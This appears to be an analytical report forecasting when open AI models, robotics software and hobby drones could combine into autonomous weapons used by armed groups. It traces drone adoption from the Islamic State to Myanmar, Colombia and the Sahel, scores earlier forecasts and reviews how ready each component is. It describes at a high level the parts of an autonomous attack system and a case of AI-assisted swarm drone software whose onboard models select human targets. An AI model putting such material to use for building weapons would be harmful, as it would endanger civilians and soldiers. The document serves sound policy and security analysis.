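# Forecasting when commodity AI, robotics software and consumer hardware add up to dangerous autonomous systems

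## What does it mean for ordinary components to add up to a dangerous autonomous system?

Small drones, the free software that keeps them level, cameras and downloadable AI models are ordinary products that farmers, film crews and students use. Armed groups use them too. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) trace the misuse of commercial drones and open-source software by groups such as the Islamic State back almost a decade in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* The forecasting problem is to predict when people outside state weapons programmes will combine such parts into machines that find and injure people with nobody controlling them.

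A person attacking a vehicle with a small drone can fly it all the way, watching through its onboard camera. This is called a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Near the end of the flight, jamming can cut the video link, and the vehicle's movement makes it hard to steer by hand. With terminal guidance, a person still picks the vehicle, but onboard software steers over the last stretch. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, by the AI company Anthropic (2026), describes this hand-over on current Ukrainian drones, where it covers the last few hundred metres. Neither drone is an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone would be one if a person launched it towards an area and its software then searched for, chose and attacked something that fit its instructions.

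The border is less clear in practice. The tracking software can lose the vehicle a person chose when it passes behind a tree, then resume on a similar one that nobody chose. A drone can also fly itself to fixed coordinates without a pilot, but it doesn't select a target, because a person chose the coordinates. "AI drone" describes all of these machines, so it is a poor term to use in a forecast.

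### What any such system needs

An autonomous system has only a few kinds of parts. A vehicle carries everything else. An autopilot, which is software on a small circuit board, keeps the vehicle stable and on course. Sensors collect information about the surroundings, and an onboard computer processes it without needing a radio link. Decision software uses the result to choose where to go and what to do. Engineers use the term "robotics stack" for the layers of software that let a machine sense, locate itself, plan and move. People join the parts, test them and work out why they failed.

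Most parts of a dangerous autonomous system can be commodity components, which anyone can buy or download without special permission. These include open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters a user can download and run on a private computer. The system can be a ground robot as well as a drone. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical attack in which a common model of cleaning robot slips in among a ministry's own robots, sweeps floors with them, and attacks when it recognises the minister. The robot is an ordinary commercial product, and only the explosive hidden inside it is a weapon from the start. The paper also notes that a drone able to deliver packages by itself need not differ much from one able to deliver explosives.

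AI can run on board a dangerous autonomous system, recognising objects or choosing the next move, or it can be used on the ground to write and correct the much smaller program that runs in flight. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project that involved both. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Anthropic's Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They trained a separate vision model to recognise targets and planned to use a small onboard language model to control whether a drone attacked, observed or returned home. The design allowed the drones to select people as targets and attack with no human decision. The team had tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards before Anthropic banned its accounts.

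Opinions differ on how hard integration is, meaning the work of making separate parts function reliably together. Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that any motivated individual or group could build a mobile weapon themselves. That is easy to believe of a piloted drone, but their evidence is too weak to show it for a drone that selects its own targets. It consists mostly of armies adopting open software and armed groups flying commercial drones. They also concede that code and data without proper testing and documentation are hard to reuse, even for experts.

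A test by the company Andon Labs illustrates the difficulty better. The surveillance task was to find a designated person in an office and follow them with a drone. Andon Labs split it into five sub-tasks, all of them necessary. Ready-made solutions exist, and Anthropic says the difficulty is in finding them, adapting them and chaining them together in real time.

As an invented example, suppose a system depends on five sub-tasks, all of them necessary, and each succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole chain then works 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. If one sub-task succeeds only two times in ten, the chain's success rate falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.2, or about 13%, and perfecting the other four would raise it only to 20%. The weak sub-task is the bottleneck, the missing or weakest component that holds back the whole system. The percentages are only illustrative, because real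 failures are not independent (a gust that throws a drone off course also blurs its camera) and joining parts creates faults that no part has alone. The pattern is still useful to forecasters because years of progress in four components can leave the danger almost unchanged, and then a gain in the fifth can change it quickly.

How reliable the system must be depends on who wants it. An army needs a weapon that works most of the time and spares its own side. A group that does not care whom it injures and can accept losing drones can use a far less reliable one. A system can therefore be dangerous without being militarily useful, and evidence that it would not meet an army's needs does not settle whether it could hurt people.

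### Who counts as outside a state programme

The forecast should include lone builders and freelance teams as well as non-state armed groups, meaning insurgent, militia, terrorist or criminal organisations outside government. For state-sponsored projects, a workable rule considers who directed the work and who integrated the components. A militia's project counts if the militia runs it and builds from parts that anyone can get, even if a government funds it. A finished autonomous weapon supplied by a government doesn't count, because it is an arms transfer and provides no evidence about commodity components.

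The Russian drone team is a borderline case. Its members claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other Russian state bodies. Anthropic could not verify this and judged them to be a freelance team doing both civilian and military work, not a state entity. On that evidence the project falls outside the category, though proof that a ministry had ordered the work would change that.

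A cell that Anthropic found in northern Yemen is harder to classify as state or non-state. It was developing guided rockets and ballistic missiles, partly with an open-source autopilot and a phone-class computer. The Iranian-backed Houthi movement governs most of that territory without wide international recognition, and Anthropic does not name a sponsor for the cell. Reasonable people could classify it either way, so a forecast that might depend on this case should specify the classification in advance.

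### Four milestones

"When will this happen?" has at least four answers, because the arrival of such systems has at least four stages.

| Milestone | Reached when | What it takes beyond the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | A complete system selects and reaches a target in a realistic trial | Integration and testing |
| First harmful use | Someone deliberately injures people with such a system | Intent, opportunity, and a reason to prefer it to a piloted drone |
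| Repeated use by one group | The same group does so again and again | Supply, replacements, trained people, and survival under pursuit |
| Spread to many groups | Several unconnected groups do so | Knowledge, kits or people that travel |

Better AI most directly affects the demonstration, but even there, having the parts does not guarantee success. The Yemeni cell worked for a sustained period and test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the cell was asking Claude why. Brundage and colleagues had noted by 2018 that software able to recognise a face and navigate through space could be used in autonomous weapons, but eight years later the Russian swarm still consisted of simulations and circuit boards.

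After a demonstration, the timing of first use, repeated use and spread depends more on motives and logistics. A group whose piloted drones already hit their targets may see no reason to replace the pilot, so first use could come many years later. A group facing heavy jamming has a strong reason to replace the pilot and might go from trial to attack in weeks. Repeated use requires a workshop that keeps running after the police or an air force has learned of it. Spread can stall if the work depends on a couple of skilled engineers who never document it.

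So one forecaster can say 2027 and another 2036 without disagreeing, if the first means a demonstration and the second means spread. Builders may also keep a demonstration secret, in which case outsiders first learn of the system when someone uses it to cause harm. Even then, wreckage or video may not show whether a person or a program picked the target. A careful forecaster names the milestone and specifies what evidence would show that it has been reached.

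### Why thresholds for single models can miss the danger

AI companies and governments mostly look for dangerous capability one model at a time. They set thresholds, and extra safeguards or legal duties apply to a model that crosses one. Some thresholds are based on the number of computing operations used in training, and others on how much the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

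The best-known compute threshold came from the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, objected that almost no existing model exceeded the general threshold, that developers could match large models with much less computing, and that narrow models built for a military task fell outside it. They also argued that the focus on hypothetical CBRN weapons had drawn attention away from military uses that were already killing people, especially intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

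The point about compute applies fully to improvised weapons. A processor doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly one high-end AI chip, would need about 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The Russian team trained its vision models on a rented graphics server, and no plausible compute threshold would cover models of that kind. A threshold that covered the large model writing the code would provide no information about the drone.

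Other parts of the critique apply less well here or are now dated. Khlaaf and colleagues worried chiefly about states and their adversaries exploiting personal data in commercial models. Their remedies, removing that data from training and separating military AI from commercial models, would do little about a converted hobby drone. They called the CBRN danger hypothetical, but Anthropic has since reported five cases of biological research on its platform that could support weapons development. They also thought restricting the release of model weights was futile, because attackers can copy a model through its public interface. Yet in Anthropic's 2026 tests of drone software, the one open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the strongest closed models, which suggests that withholding weights at least delays attackers' access to the strongest capabilities.

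Laboratories' formal frameworks have changed since 2024, but not much in this direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list for research, and leaves conventional weapons and robotics off both lists. The framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One improvised drone attack falls far short of that threshold, but a long campaign by many groups could reach it even if no single attack came close.

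An outcome is "net new" if it was out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. People could already injure others with hobby drones in 2021, so a piloted attack is not net new. An attack in which a handful of people send out many drones with no pilots might be. OpenAI set a high threshold to keep attention on the gravest harms, and it deals with lesser ones by other means. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. The pressure to revise it came from cybersecurity, where the company's Astra model was nearing the framework's highest level. OpenAI announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached that level.

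Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer, listing robotics and weapons development among the fields in which automated research could threaten international security. But the threshold is AI that can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams, and for now the company evaluates only AI research against it. An armed group may need only the help of one competent engineer. These omissions can carry over into law because, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

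Everyday enforcement has changed more clearly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported conventional weapons as a new category of misuse, published its tests of drone software, and described new classifiers, which detect and block requests for help with weapons. Anthropic expects the classifiers to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses, and they cannot block requests to an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. Robotics has even less oversight. Righetti and Boulanin found no regulation specific to the field and little guidance on what researchers should release, whereas preprint servers in biology screen submissions for potentially dangerous material.

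A threshold suited to combined systems would have to measure how much more a group of a given size, skill and budget achieves with AI help than without it, when the group already has all the other commodity components. Anthropic says its drone tests do not directly measure this difference, which is called uplift.

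## How did hobby drones spread through armed conflict, and who foresaw it?

Armed groups have already taken the hobby drone, a commodity product, through all four milestones. It went from shops to battlefields within a few years, most of the dates are public, and several analysts had written down what they expected long beforehand. It is probably the best precedent for forecasting autonomous systems, but people piloted nearly all of these drones. Their history is therefore good evidence about motive, supply and imitation, but poor evidence about software that chooses its own target.

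### The Islamic State's drones, 2013 to 2017

Armed groups wanted drones before shops sold good ones. Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese movement, flew a probably Iranian-made drone over northern Israel in 2004 and sent at least three more across the border in the 2006 war. Groups without state backing achieved even less. Håvard Haugstvedt, a researcher who collects public reports of drone attacks by non-state groups, found only 13 attacks worldwide from 2006 to 2016.

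In 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, a camera drone that later became the Islamic State's favourite. In August 2014 the group published drone footage of a Syrian air base it was about to capture. It began arming drones in 2015 or 2016. General Raymond Thomas of the US Army later recalled a 24-hour period in early 2017, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, when 70 drones flew and his side could respond only with small arms. Haugstvedt counted 252 drone attacks in 2017, most of them by the Islamic State.

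The Phantom explains only part of this, because the Islamic State also had territory in which to experiment undisturbed, a dedicated drone unit, and front companies that bought parts abroad. After it lost its cities, Haugstvedt's worldwide total fell to 35 in 2018, even though the drones on sale had kept improving. By then other groups had picked up the idea. Militants in Syria attacked a Russian air base with more than a dozen drones that year. The total rose unevenly to 265 in 2023, when Hamas used small commercial drones in the first wave of its October attack on Israel.

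### Mexico, Myanmar, Colombia and the Sahel

Mexico's cartels also adopted armed drones, although the country had no civil war or caliphate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. The rise from 5 to 107 came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so it cannot have resulted from cartel operatives joining Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, as press reports described in 2025.

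Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and resistance groups made their first reported drone attack that December, in the Sagaing region. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) counts more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups since then, in over 600 places. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) logs political violence worldwide. In late 2023 an alliance of groups used large numbers of drones in an offensive that captured much of northern Shan state. A year later, a raid on an air base and an army base at Meiktila used 24 drones. The raid took nearly a year to plan, and the groups lost a dozen drones between the trials and the attack.

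The army then caught up. It formed a dedicated drone unit in 2024, after training from China and Russia. Some of its drones closely resemble designs the resistance had long been making. It also jammed the rebels' radio links and asked China to block the export of parts. One small group in Sagaing lost seven drones to jammers and went back to fighting on the ground. Resistance fighters described the same reversal in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). Of 55 drone strike events in the first eight weeks of 2026, the army carried out 40 and the resistance 12, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026).

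Drone attacks began later in Colombia but spread faster. ACLED recorded one in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The number of municipalities affected rose from 12 to 41 in 2025, and by then almost every major armed group was probably flying armed drones.

Armed groups in Africa mostly used drones for reconnaissance and filming for years before they attacked with them. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) dates the first reconnaissance to about 2020. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, began the first sustained campaign of armed drone attacks in September 2023. The Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in northern Mali, followed in July 2024. Islamic State West Africa Province had used drones for reconnaissance since 2020 and made its first armed drone attack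 in December 2024. The Islamic State's Sahel branch went from reconnaissance to attack in less than three years, from August 2022 to May 2025. Africa Defense Forum, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost triple the number the year before, with JNIM and the Azawad front responsible for more than half.

Dass suggests that reconnaissance may be a marker of attacks to come, and thinks it is only a matter of time before the slower groups arm their drones. He may be right that groups progress from one to the other, but the timing is hard to predict because the interval can be under three years or over five. Al-Shabaab in Somalia filmed an assault from the air in January 2020 and had still made no armed drone attack when Dass wrote in October 2025.

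### How long each step took

In the table, "routine" means an average of at least two attacks a month over a year. All times are counted from 2013, because the Phantom went on sale that year.

| Place | First armed use | Years after the Phantom | Routine use | Years from first to routine | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria | 2015 or 2016 | 2–3 | 2017 | 1–2 | Other militants in Syria, 2018 |
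| Mexico | 2020 at the latest | 7 at most | 2021 | 1 or more | No clear date |
| Myanmar | December 2021 | 8 | 2022 or 2023 | 1–2 | An alliance of groups by late 2023; the army from 2024 |
| Sahel | September 2023 | 10 | 2025 | 2 | Azawad front, July 2024; Islamic State, May 2025 |
| Colombia | 2023 | 10 | 2024 | 1 | Almost all major groups by 2025 |

The first lag ranges from two to ten years, so a product's release date is a poor guide to when somebody will attack with it. Measuring every lag from a single start date slightly exaggerates this variation. JNIM flies DJI's Mavic 2 and Mavic 3, which came out in 2018 and 2021, and its lag is two to five years when measured from their release. Local events often matter more than the product. Myanmar's resistance first attacked with hobby drones eight years after the Phantom's release but only ten months after the coup. Colombia is harder to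 explain, since it had both armed groups and hobby drones throughout the decade.

The second lag, from the first drone attack in a country to routine use, was much steadier, at a year or two in the five places in the table. This pattern may not carry over to autonomous systems, and it comes from a biased sample. The table includes these places because drones became common there, so a group that tried once and gave up would not appear. Most of the figures are also totals for whole countries, which mix repeated use by one group with spread to many. The cases still show that routine use can follow within a year or two, so defenders should not count on having longer.

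### What drove adoption in Myanmar

Bata and Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), give four reasons why Myanmar's armed groups adopted drones so quickly: commercial components were widely available, knowledge of how to use them was open to anyone, decentralised networks passed that knowledge between groups, and workshops improvised whatever the groups could not buy.

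According to ACLED's interviews with 17 people, including resistance members, army defectors and journalists, groups began with drones made for photography and farming. They later used commercial parts to build their own, which flew further and carried more. An organisation called Shar Htoo Waw trained other groups and supplied them with materials, and Burmese people abroad sent money. The groups that formed after the coup lacked the arms factories and trading links of the older ethnic armies, and drones were their only aircraft.

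Components and open knowledge made drone adoption possible in Myanmar, but they can't explain why it happened there, because they were also available in dozens of countries that saw no such adoption. The sharing networks, the workshops and above all the need for some kind of air power were local, so they more likely explain the speed of adoption.

The decline in resistance attacks also suggests that cheap supply was necessary. The price of an agricultural drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 as China closed some border crossings, the currency fell and official sellers withdrew. Attacks became rarer as drones became harder to buy. But the army also improved its jamming over the same period, and ACLED attributes the decline to both the supply problems and the jamming.

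In Africa, armed groups seem to have learned to use drones mainly from experienced people. Dass cites a UN report that 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad basin in late 2024 to help with drones. Islamic State's West Africa branch made its first armed drone attack that December, after at least a year of experimenting on its own. A colonel linked to the Azawad front's drone operations joined JNIM in mid-2024, and JNIM's drone activity has increased since. Both groups gained from experienced help even though instructions were already online. If AI models can do part of an experienced trainer's job, they would shorten the time such groups need to learn.

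### Why the counts disagree

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups that used a drone in an attack at least once in the past five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. This is the largest figure in circulation, but it includes groups that used a drone only once, and there may be many of those. The count also depends on what is considered a group. Myanmar's resistance alone consists of hundreds of armed organisations, many of them small and local, so a single war could account for a large part of the total.

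The spread of drones to new armed groups apparently slowed in 2025, although ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential. If 58 groups started using drones in 2025, the other 411 started over the previous four years, or about 103 a year. (Some of the 411 may have started before the five-year period, which would lower that average.) Attacks in Colombia and the Sahel multiplied over the same year. A forecaster who looked only at the cumulative number of groups would miss the slowdown.

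An older count puts the number of non-state groups holding drones at about 65, far below the 469 counted as having attacked with them. Every group that attacks with a drone has held one, so the two counts can't cover the same groups and years. The difference must come from the date of the count, where the counters looked, and whether they treated a village militia as a separate group. Dividing 469 by 65 therefore wouldn't show that drones had spread sevenfold.

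Counts of attacks differ for other reasons, including how strikes are grouped into events. In its Myanmar data, ACLED counts several strikes on one place in a day as a single event, and it records strikes during a ground battle as part of that battle. Twenty drones sent at one base in an afternoon therefore add one event, or none if a ground battle is under way. These rules are sensible for comparing wars, but they undercount drones most where groups use them heavily.

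That may help explain the gap between two counts of drone attacks in Colombia. The defence ministry recorded none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. Its figure was 1.6 times ACLED's in 2024 and 2.2 times in 2025, and the gap would widen if attackers began sending more drones at a time. The ministry also hears from its own units about attacks that no newspaper covers. But ACLED had one attack in 2023 that the ministry didn't record, so the ministry's list doesn't simply add to ACLED's. The Guardian gives no reason for the gap. Between 2024 and 2025, ACLED's count rose about fourfold and the ministry's more than fivefold, so a forecast can rely more safely on the direction of the trend than on its steepness.

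Some datasets cannot be reconciled. Haugstvedt found 116 attacks worldwide in 2022, half the 233 reported for Mexico alone. In his data, 91% of attacks were in the Middle East and North Africa, and War on the Rocks gives a similar share. The share could not be that high if the Mexican and Burmese figures counted the same kind of event. He may have required stronger evidence, or missed reports in Spanish and Burmese.

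Researchers also count different things. *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups* (Figueiredo, 2024), an earlier UNIDIR study of Africa, counted incidents of drone use rather than attacks, from January 2018 to June 2023. Its data end about three months before JNIM began its armed drone campaign, so anyone extrapolating from them would have missed the rise in drone attacks in the Sahel. Rankings differ too. LSE IDEAS, a foreign policy centre at the London School of Economics, ranks Myanmar second in the title of *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (2026), while ACLED's list ranks it third, very likely because ACLED counts Russia and Ukraine as two countries and LSE IDEAS counts their war as one.

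### How the early forecasts turned out

The early forecasters did well at predicting whether hobby drones would spread through armed conflict, but much worse at predicting when it would happen, who would use them, and how much harm they would do.

Dennis Gormley, an American specialist in missile proliferation, and Eugene Miasnikov, a Russian arms control researcher, both foresaw the threat a decade before the Phantom's successors were flying over Mosul. Gormley (2003), in *New developments in unmanned air vehicles and land-attack cruise missiles*, warned that satellite navigation, commercial satellite images and digital maps had put crude unmanned weapons within reach of terrorist groups. He also pointed out that a Patriot interceptor cost $2–5 million, while a kit aeroplane converted into an armed drone cost about $50,000. Miasnikov (2004), in *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial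 Vehicles*, published in English in 2005, noted that nobody had yet reported such an attack, but concluded that the threat existed and would grow.

Gormley and Miasnikov disagreed about which aircraft posed the main threat. Gormley worried about converted light aircraft and cruise missiles. In *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons*, written about 2005, he saw model aircraft as limited because they could lift only a few pounds. Miasnikov came closer to predicting what happened. In *The Threat of the Use of Small UAVs by Terrorists* (2011), which looked back at his earlier report, he argued that model aircraft were the most likely danger because small loads could do serious damage and nobody controlled the parts or the skills. Hobbyists had already flown a five-kilogram model by autopilot from Canada to Ireland.

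Neither gave a date. Gormley came nearest, estimating that a terrorist group would need at least two years of determined effort, and some outside help, to make an aircraft fly itself to a target. He argued that combining commercially available parts into a reliable system takes skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. In 2003 a New Zealand engineer, Bruce Simpson, had set out to build a cruise missile in his garage for under $5,000, but the government stopped him before he could test it. Gormley doubted that it would have worked. He called the threat "low-probability, but high-consequence" and added that rapid technical progress could change his assessment.

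He was right about integration but did not foresee what happened, because armed groups never had to solve that problem. DJI solved it in a product sold as a camera, and the groups only had to attach something to a machine that already flew well, which is far easier. The same could happen with autonomy. Engineers with no thought of weapons might build the hard part into an ordinary product, and an estimate of how long a terrorist group would need to do that work would then be irrelevant.

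Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used a better method and reached a more cautious answer in *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland: Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Cruise Missiles* (2008). They compared drones and cruise missiles with an attacker's other options, weighing the benefits, costs and risks to the attacker, and concluded that these weapons were a "niche threat". SpaceNews reported at the time that RAND expected most adversaries to choose cheaper means, and that it advised spending on police work and export controls before interceptors.

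*UAVs and Cruise Missiles as Asymmetric Threats* asked about attacks on the United States, and its answer has held up reasonably well, since the great surge in drone attacks came in conflicts elsewhere. Two of its premises did not hold up. It treated drones as expensive, but they became cheap within a few years, which changed how they compared with other options. It also argued that the small number of known cases suggested that interest was not widespread. But the 13 attacks Haugstvedt counted over eleven years came just before 252 in a single year. When a missing component is holding everyone back, a small number of past attacks is weak evidence of how many will follow once that component goes on sale.

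None of the forecasters was quite right about who the attackers would be. Gormley and Miasnikov wrote mainly about terrorists striking cities and crowds, and Miasnikov thought crowded places were the most vulnerable. In practice, insurgents and cartels carried out most of the attacks, usually against armed opponents. Most of the Colombian attacks hit police, army patrols and rival groups. In Haugstvedt's dataset, 58% of attacks were on defended targets, down from 71% in an earlier version, so the share on civilians and other soft targets is growing.

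The forecasters greatly overestimated the harm of a single attack. Gormley and Miasnikov both thought of drones partly as carriers of biological weapons, and Miasnikov cited a simulation in which an anthrax attack killed 123,000 people. Even the Myanmar army, which has far more resources than any rebel group, had killed at least 191 people in about 570 drone strikes by mid-2025, or roughly one death for every three strikes. Some attacks were much deadlier, such as the Islamic State attack in Niger in May 2025, which used drones and killed 64 soldiers. But most of the damage came from hundreds of small attacks that wore down garrisons and helped rebels take towns, a pattern that none of the early forecasters described.

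The 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, took the opposite view of scale, showing swarms of palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill politicians and students in large numbers. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, replied within weeks in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that terrorists could use small armed drones, as some already did. But he doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians, that the drones would be impossible to defend against, and that terrorists could both obtain them in bulk and coordinate a huge attack. Events so far favour Scharre, but they are only limited evidence against the film because it gave no date.

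Scharre also co-wrote a February 2018 report with Brundage and 24 others, which considered only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. It listed armed groups weaponising consumer drones, which had already happened. It also forecast attacks with systems that people could not feasibly direct by remote control, such as a swarm of thousands of tiny drones. No non-state group is known to have carried out such an attack. However, the five-year limit applied only to which technologies the report considered, so it did not predict an attack by 2023.

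| Forecast | Whether | When | Who | How harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gormley, 2003 and about 2005 | Right, but with larger aircraft | No date; at least two years' work | Expected states and terrorists; missed cartels | Too high for one attack |
| Miasnikov, 2004 and 2011 | Right, and in 2011 right about small aircraft | No date | Expected terrorists attacking crowds | Too high for one attack |
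| Jackson and colleagues, 2008 | Mostly right for the United States | No date | Asked only about attacks on the United States | Nearer the mark |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Not so far | No date | Attackers unidentified | Far too high so far |
| Scharre, 2017 | Right so far | No date | Right that small-scale users already existed | Right so far |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Armed hobby drones already in use; no swarm of thousands | Five-year limit on technology only | Individuals and organisations in general | Swarm attack has not happened |

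The scores probably overstate the field's accuracy. People remember Gormley and Miasnikov because drones did become weapons, and nobody keeps a list of the analysts who warned about devices that never did. Warnings can also have unwanted effects. In 2008 a regional branch of Russia's interior ministry cited Miasnikov's report when it ordered its police to seek information from model aircraft clubs about possible terrorists. He learned of the order only when hobbyists posted it online, and said in 2011 that he did not know whether it had prevented anything or done harm.

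## Which components can anyone obtain, and how fast are they improving?

Armed groups took up hobby drones after DJI began selling a ready-made machine that flew well, which had been the hardest part to get. An autonomous system needs other parts too, and they have improved at very different speeds. Vehicles, autopilots and small onboard computers have been good enough for years, and vision models are good enough for simple jobs. Models that turn pictures and instructions into robot movements still fail most of the time in unfamiliar places, although the best score on one demanding test more than doubled in the summer of 2026. Language models that could write the software to connect these parts are free to download, and are a few months to a year behind the best closed models.

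### Vehicles

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged robots by how reliably they do particular jobs outside the laboratory. Companies already pay for robots that only have to get somewhere, such as delivery robots and underwater inspection craft, but most robots that have to handle objects remain in the laboratory. Moving around tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Moving around also involves no contact forces, and movement skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably than handling skills.

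For most attacks a vehicle only has to arrive. The problem of robot hands, which holds back household robots, hardly affects a flying drone.

Flying drones are the closest to commodity use. A basic camera drone costs a few hundred dollars, comes ready to fly, and can often follow a cyclist its owner selects on a screen. Practitioners told Rivière and Denain that delivery drones are highly reliable because they fly above obstacles and traffic, though the services still cover only small zones. Endurance is the main limit. Even high-endurance models fly for only about two hours, and ordinary hobby drones for much less. Prices can also rise, as they did in Myanmar.

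Wheeled robots run for 10 to 20 hours, but at roughly 7 kilometres an hour, and they struggle on slopes and rough ground. Delivery robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Basic research models have become much cheaper. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a 2026 post by a former Meta robotics researcher, compares the $25,000 home robot that Meta's team once used with newer designs that cost less than a tenth as much.

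Four-legged robots cope with rougher ground and can reach 15 kilometres an hour, but the best last only two hours. Humanoids are the furthest from commodity use. Rivière and Denain give prices of $13,500 for a small one from the Chinese company Unitree, $20,000 for 1X's Neo and $130,000 for Figure's model. Humanoids have the advantage of hands and a shape that fits spaces built for people, but hand work is what robots do least reliably. In one demonstration, the Unitree robot spilled water on the leaves and the floor while watering plants.

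### Autopilots and onboard computers

Open autopilots are free, and the circuit boards that run them are cheap. The autopilots are also old, since the hobbyists' transatlantic flight came long before the Phantom. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian drone makers now widely use one open-source flight-control program to build attack drones. ROS, an open software ecosystem for civilian robots, also has a military offshoot. Further improvement in autopilots will therefore barely change the forecast. Their main limit is that they cannot recognise anything around the vehicle.

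Recognition needs an onboard computer. The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then crashes into it. It tracks targets with a commercial computing module from the American company Nvidia, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia released that module in 2017, so ordinary hardware has been fast enough for tracking for most of a decade. In December 2024 the company halved the price of its entry-level robot computer, from $499 to $249.

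Limits on power, weight and heat prevent a small drone from carrying the kind of computer that runs a large language model, so its onboard software has to be much smaller.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile. The Lancet drone shows that a state's arms industry can get Western chips in wartime, but it is weaker evidence about small groups, which lack a state's purchasing networks and, like Myanmar's resistance, can struggle when supplies tighten.

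### Vision models

A vision model finds and labels objects in an image, and tracking software follows them from one frame to the next. Anyone can download open versions, and the smaller ones run on the computers just described. People can also train their own, as the Russian freelance team did on a rented server.

In a competition that the former Meta researcher helped to run, this component was already good enough to reuse, while learned movement was not. Robots had to find any named object in a home and move it somewhere else. About 60 teams entered. The winner, both in simulation and in a real apartment, combined conventional planning software with a vision model that recognises objects from a written description. It beat systems that had tried to learn the whole job.

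Larger models have since become much better at understanding how objects fit together. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes a test in which models answer questions about 60 photos of three furniture builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. But these scores are weak evidence of what a small model can do on a moving drone in poor light.

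There is little public evidence on that point. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite specifications suggesting that at least 14 loitering munitions can track or attack individual people autonomously. They add that manufacturers and governments are often vague about what the targeting software can do and whether anyone has used it without human oversight. The specifications are also written to sell the weapons, so they are poor evidence of how often the weapons pick the right person.

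### Models that turn images and instructions into movement

A robot model takes in camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs movements. Many are vision-language-action models, which developers build by taking a model already trained on pictures and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Several good ones are free to download. Nearly all testing uses robot arms on tables.

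The best-known open robot model is π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Its results depend heavily on who tests it and where. Physical Intelligence reported 83% success in conditions resembling the model's training data. Other developers and university groups have since run it on their own tasks, including in *A1* (2026), which presents a rival open model, and *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), which compares robot models with a general-purpose one. The most demanding tests are in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 30 models in simulation and 10 on real robots.

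| Who tested π0.5 | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | Similar to its training data | 83% |
| *A1* | Real robots, run by a rival's developers | 47.5% |
| *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* | Ten simulated tasks, with no training on them | 36% |
| Chen and colleagues | 18 tasks on real robots, after training for the benchmark | 12.8% |
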